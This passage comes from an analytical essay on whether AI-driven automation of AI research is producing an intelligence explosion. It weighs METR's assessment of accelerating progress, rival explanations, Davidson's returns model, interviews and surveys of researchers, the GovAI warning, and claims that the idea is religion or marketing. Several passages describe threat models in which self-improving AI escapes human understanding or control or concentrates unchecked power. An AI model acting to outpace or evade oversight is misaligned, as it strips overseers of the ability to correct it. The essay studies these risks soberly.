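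In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposed a simple explanation that does not involve a feedback loop: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The chips it had bought in the meantime were ready for larger runs. The arithmetic fits this fairly well. Spread evenly over the four years since GPT-3.5, the whole fall in loss comes to about 0.05 a year, a little over twice the old rate and far less than seven times it.

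The bend could also be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which can shift the scores. It also admits that its sample is small. Toby Ord worries about this, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it himself.

Other measures of OpenAI's progress have no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR offered on 5 December to explain the mismatch. According to METR, models differ in how well they use a long output, so one could become much better at predicting the next piece of text without improving as much on tasks that take thousands of pieces. Oddly, the break at Anthropic is in the capability index, while the break at OpenAI is in the loss.

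Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. One also cannot tell from loss who or what found the improvements. Pachocki expects that AI may help produce a burst of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not credit AI with most of the recent ones.

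### Telling a loop from money, chips and people

AI companies have been spending more, buying more chips and hiring more people all along. Any of these would improve their models without a feedback loop, as would a good new training method. The explanations predict different things.

| What to look at | Self-feeding loop | More money, chips and people | One new training method |
|---|---|---|---|
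| Pace while outside inputs grow steadily | Keeps rising | Stays the same | Rises once, then levels off |
| When the pace picks up | After a better model goes to work inside the company | After spending or hiring picks up | When each company adopts the method |
| Taking AI tools away from some research teams | Slows them, and by more with each new model | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |

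METR's finding about training compute is evidence that chips are not the whole explanation at Anthropic. Money is harder to rule out, because it also pays for data, staff and experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The combined growth rate can rise like this without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

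Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A chart of the best model from any company can similarly suggest acceleration when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. This is a good reason to study companies one at a time, as METR did.

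The best rival explanation for METR's result is a new training method. After the assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models had also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it too seems to have been steady before and after. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted the same method later. If a self-improvement loop had been running since 2024, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast by now, but each company has sped up only once.

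METR allows that something other than AI helped start the acceleration, but attributes most of its continuation to AI. The distinction makes sense, because gains from a new method should shrink as researchers use up the easy ones. But OpenAI's record fits this explanation poorly, since progress there kept its higher pace for a good while when agents could do little. Anthropic redacted some of METR's evidence, including its reasons for preferring AI as the explanation.

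In *dprkay's Shortform*, a commenter called dprkay (2026) replotted the public part of METR's data and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Mythos was an unusually large model, so the jump may owe more to size than to AI research assistants. That would still leave an acceleration to explain, but a smaller one. METR's data include the date when most employees could first use each internal model. With more generations of models, researchers could check whether the pace picks up some months after each date, as would be expected from a self-improvement loop.

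The cleanest test would be for a company to give some randomly chosen research teams only last year's model for a few months, then compare their results with those of teams that had the current model and the same compute. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the benefit of the newer model was growing. The experiment would slow a company in a race, but being wrong about whether the benefit is growing would do much more harm.

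The strongest models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, which hides further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. Public counts of new discoveries offer a check from outside the laboratories, and METR researchers have begun to examine such counts for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

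### From a doubled pace to an explosion

If METR is right, AI already greatly speeds up AI research at one leading company. That conflicts with the view of Naam, who saw no acceleration in earlier data. It doesn't show that the acceleration will reinforce itself, because an explosion needs the pace to keep rising and METR has measured only one increase.

The data available at the end of 2026 would be consistent with quite different futures. Suppose that Anthropic is now making two years of progress in each calendar year. If that pace holds, it will make six years of progress in the next three years. If the pace doubles every year, it will make 28. If half of the extra speed disappears each year as ideas get harder to find, it will make just under four.

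Tom Davidson, whose estimates with Daniel Eth put the returns to research on both sides of the threshold, splits the question into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): how much research labour a more capable model adds, how much that labour adds to total research effort after allowing for compute, and how much progress the extra effort brings.

He revised his view of the first link considerably, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have added a lot of labour. He changed his view on compute only a little. The doubling came without faster growth in training compute, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic view, that progress can go no faster than the scarcest input allows. The doubling does not show that labour can replace compute indefinitely. Even under the nearly sixfold ceiling that follows from Epoch AI's manufacturing estimate, a company could double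 its pace twice before compute limited it.

AI might also be saving compute by choosing better experiments, as the models in *TasteVal* did. That would affect the pace in the same way as extra labour, and the public figures are not enough to tell the two apart. They are also not enough to tell whether each generation now brings larger gains or only arrives sooner. This difference matters because Ord expects generation times to have a minimum.

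On the last link, Davidson notes that some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made gains easier to find for a while. If AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes, research effort must have become more productive instead. Either way, one of the links is stronger than he had thought. But progress from an unusually fruitful new method may not recur.

Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is somewhat more likely, though he writes that it "still could go either way". Even if AI progress never becomes self-reinforcing, he expects automation to make it two to three times as fast, and he does not think people are ready for that.

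## Who expects an explosion, and the charge that it is religion or marketing

Davidson has studied intelligence explosions for years and still thinks the question is open. Other AI researchers are divided, and their views vary partly with where they work. Some critics dismiss the idea as science fiction, a substitute for religion, or a way to sell shares.

### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine worked at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

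| What participants said | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| AI will develop from a coding assistant into an increasingly independent researcher | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| AI cannot achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

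Field and colleagues did not count how many participants expected an explosion. But if 20 of the 25 thought automated research was an urgent risk and 16 doubted explosive growth, at least 11 must have held both views. Seventeen worried that AI would change faster than people could understand or control it. Compute was the limit participants mentioned most often, coming up in 11 interviews.

Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while university researchers more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working. A doctoral student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to make pretraining much more efficient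 within a year or two.

The two groups also work under different pressures. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, while one participant said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers thought they were better informed because they had watched AI improve up close and had seen earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and some participants pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors. The four former employees, whose views were mixed, provide a rough check because they saw much of the same progress and then left, although some may still own shares.

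The study can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and about one in seven took part. Only one author identified the themes in the interviews, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants' answers into categories for the charts.

### Surveys, statements and forecasts

The largest survey is too old to show what researchers expect now. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, when AI did very little of its developers' research. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

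*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favor that policy because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting an explosion.

A good survey would ask separately whether AI will match human researchers and how much faster progress would then become. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but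 a larger survey could ask the same question.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They also wrote that it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress.

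Some company leaders have given dates for the automation of AI research. According to Lermen (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI predicted an automated research "intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its intern in September 2026, so Pachocki's first prediction came true on time, at least by OpenAI's own definition. But these forecasts are only about automation, and an explosion would also need high enough returns to research.

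Others see little new in the same developments. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, describes the same disagreement between observers who think Good's feedback loop is starting and others who compare AI tools to the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

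### The September 2026 warning

In late September 2026, news outlets reported that AI pioneers had warned of an intelligence explosion. The warning came in the paper by Chan and colleagues, which GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI, published on 28 September. It has 22 authors and no separate list of signatories. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The paper draws partly on earlier research by two of its authors, Davidson and Eth.

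Chan and colleagues write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think, on evidence they call preliminary, that this could cause an intelligence explosion, but they do not say how likely one is. Some of the coverage was less cautious. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, though he added later in the article that Chan and colleagues consider this far from certain.

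They warn that if an explosion happened, AI could change faster than society could adapt, people could lose control of it, and one state or company could turn a small lead into power that nobody could check. The most extreme outcome they mention is human extinction. They want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, placing independent auditors inside them, and preparing ways to limit or pause automated research.

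The paper's most striking figure is that AI might eventually make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks. Chan and colleagues calculated this with the Jones growth equation:

1. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last.
2. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months.
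3. By that time progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a tenth of a year is about five weeks.

This calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the start and that compute and data never run short. Its λ is also surprisingly high, implying that twice as many researchers would find 2.6 times as much, whereas economists usually expect less than twice as much because some work is duplicated. If λ were 0.6 and the returns to research were the same, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. The returns are also uncertain, and in two of the three areas their 90% range includes values below one, at which progress would slow down.

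Chan and colleagues also estimate that a single company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way. But models as good as the best researchers might cost much more to run than today's models.

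### From "the Rapture for nerds" to a share sale

The comparison with religion is nearly as old as Vinge's essay. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase that the SF Encyclopedia quotes in its definition. Some Christians believe that God will take the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture, and MacLeod's joke is that technical people who reject this belief expect much the same from computers. Stross used a version of the phrase when he argued against the Singularity in 2011.

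Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, developed the comparison to religion in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He disputed the premises of Bostrom's argument, but he also judged the idea by its effect on the people who believed it. He thought it flattered programmers by making their work the most important in history, and gave atheists a god they could build. He considered it reasonable to reject an idea on these grounds, as people reject a cult without first refuting its whole doctrine.

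Stross later complained about what technologists choose to build. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in November 2023, Stross said that rich men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He said that science-fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists. This is a good reason not to copy a novel, but it doesn't show that the technology in the novel is impossible, and if technologists can build it, the writers were better at predicting the future than Stross allows.

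The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) connects the idea to company valuations in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The essay appeared in November 2026, two days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom" and points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful in assessing the company.

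Most of the essay is about the technology. Developers have recently improved their models largely by rewarding answers that a program can check, which works well for mathematics and code. Salvaggio doubts that this will produce the other abilities that research needs, and cites a test from the summer of 2026. AI agents received the research questions from unpublished papers that people had submitted to a major conference, then designed and ran their own studies, which human researchers graded. The agents were good at building the software for their experiments, but when an approach failed, they did not recognise this and start again.

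Salvaggio then asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An improvement loop needs a source of information about which changes are improvements. Without new information, many copies of one model might keep repeating themselves, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

A howling loudspeaker is a runaway feedback loop in which the sound grows until the amplifier reaches its limit. It produces only noise because nothing in the loop selects for better sound. AI research can select for better ideas, because an experiment can fail even if the model that designed it predicted success. The comparison works better for research with no clear test of success, where agents may have little feedback except from copies of themselves.

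In practice, the "self" in "self-improvement" is usually a whole company. An explosion requires that the company's progress no longer depend on how fast people can choose problems and judge results.

### Testing the charge

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on whether each machine improves enough on the last, and soon enough, regardless of who predicts it. Good made his argument before Vinge or Stross had published any fiction about it, and he had no AI company to promote.

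The resemblance to religion would matter more if believers held their view regardless of the evidence. Field and colleagues asked participants what milestones they expected and what would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 interviews discussed such evidence. One professor's example was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. The computer-checked Riemann proof has since far exceeded that, although most software has no such complete check. Cegłowski's approach makes sense when listeners cannot test a doctrine themselves. They can now test parts of the intelligence explosion scenario, though not Vinge's claim that what comes after the Singularity is unknowable.

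Fiction may still help explain why people left some assumptions unexamined for so long. A novelist can have one machine design a better one in a single sentence, and readers don't ask how long the training took. Good and Vinge said little about how long each generation would take, and Ord's theorem on the subject came only in 2026. A lack of data could explain the delay equally well.

Stories also affect how researchers discuss the subject today. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that "the term singularity is good" and compared it to an event horizon, which is close to Vinge's image of a black hole. Before asking whether participants expected an explosion, the interviewers asked about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in a single year, and described it to anyone who did not know it. Some participants may therefore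 have had this story in mind when they answered.

Many people with nothing to sell take the scenario seriously, which would be surprising if it were only marketing. They include Hinton, who has left Google, and Barto, a university researcher. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, said in the Fortune article that fully autonomous self-improvement was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". A warning can still help a company by making its product sound powerful, or by leading to rules that hurt its rivals. Chan and colleagues themselves worry that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

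Commercial interest matters most where the evidence comes from the companies. Chan and colleagues rely on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of their evidence about automation, including Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Clark, one of the authors, also co-wrote an Anthropic report that the paper cites. The paper lists another author, Dawn Song, only under the University of California, Berkeley, although Song's name also appears on the July statement by company employees. Anthropic's estimate is still one company's account of its own work, and citing it in a paper with 22 distinguished authors does not make it more reliable. METR's assessment is more useful on this point, despite the redactions.

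Sceptics have motives too. One professor told Field and colleagues that academics treat a failure to criticise as a sign of ignorance, and a company researcher thought that universities avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor from China said that AI companies there are sceptical of an explosion and mainly want to make money from applications, and a company that sells them might well prefer its customers to see AI as an ordinary tool. Klainerman, who argues that AI cannot do the most creative part of mathematics, may have a personal stake in that claim because he is a mathematician.

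Both sides also have connections with science fiction. Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, has written three science fiction novels about a drug that makes people telepathic. Neither his novels nor anyone's shares in Anthropic can settle whether he is right about the loop. It would help much more if AI companies published how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI systems as researchers, which they could do.
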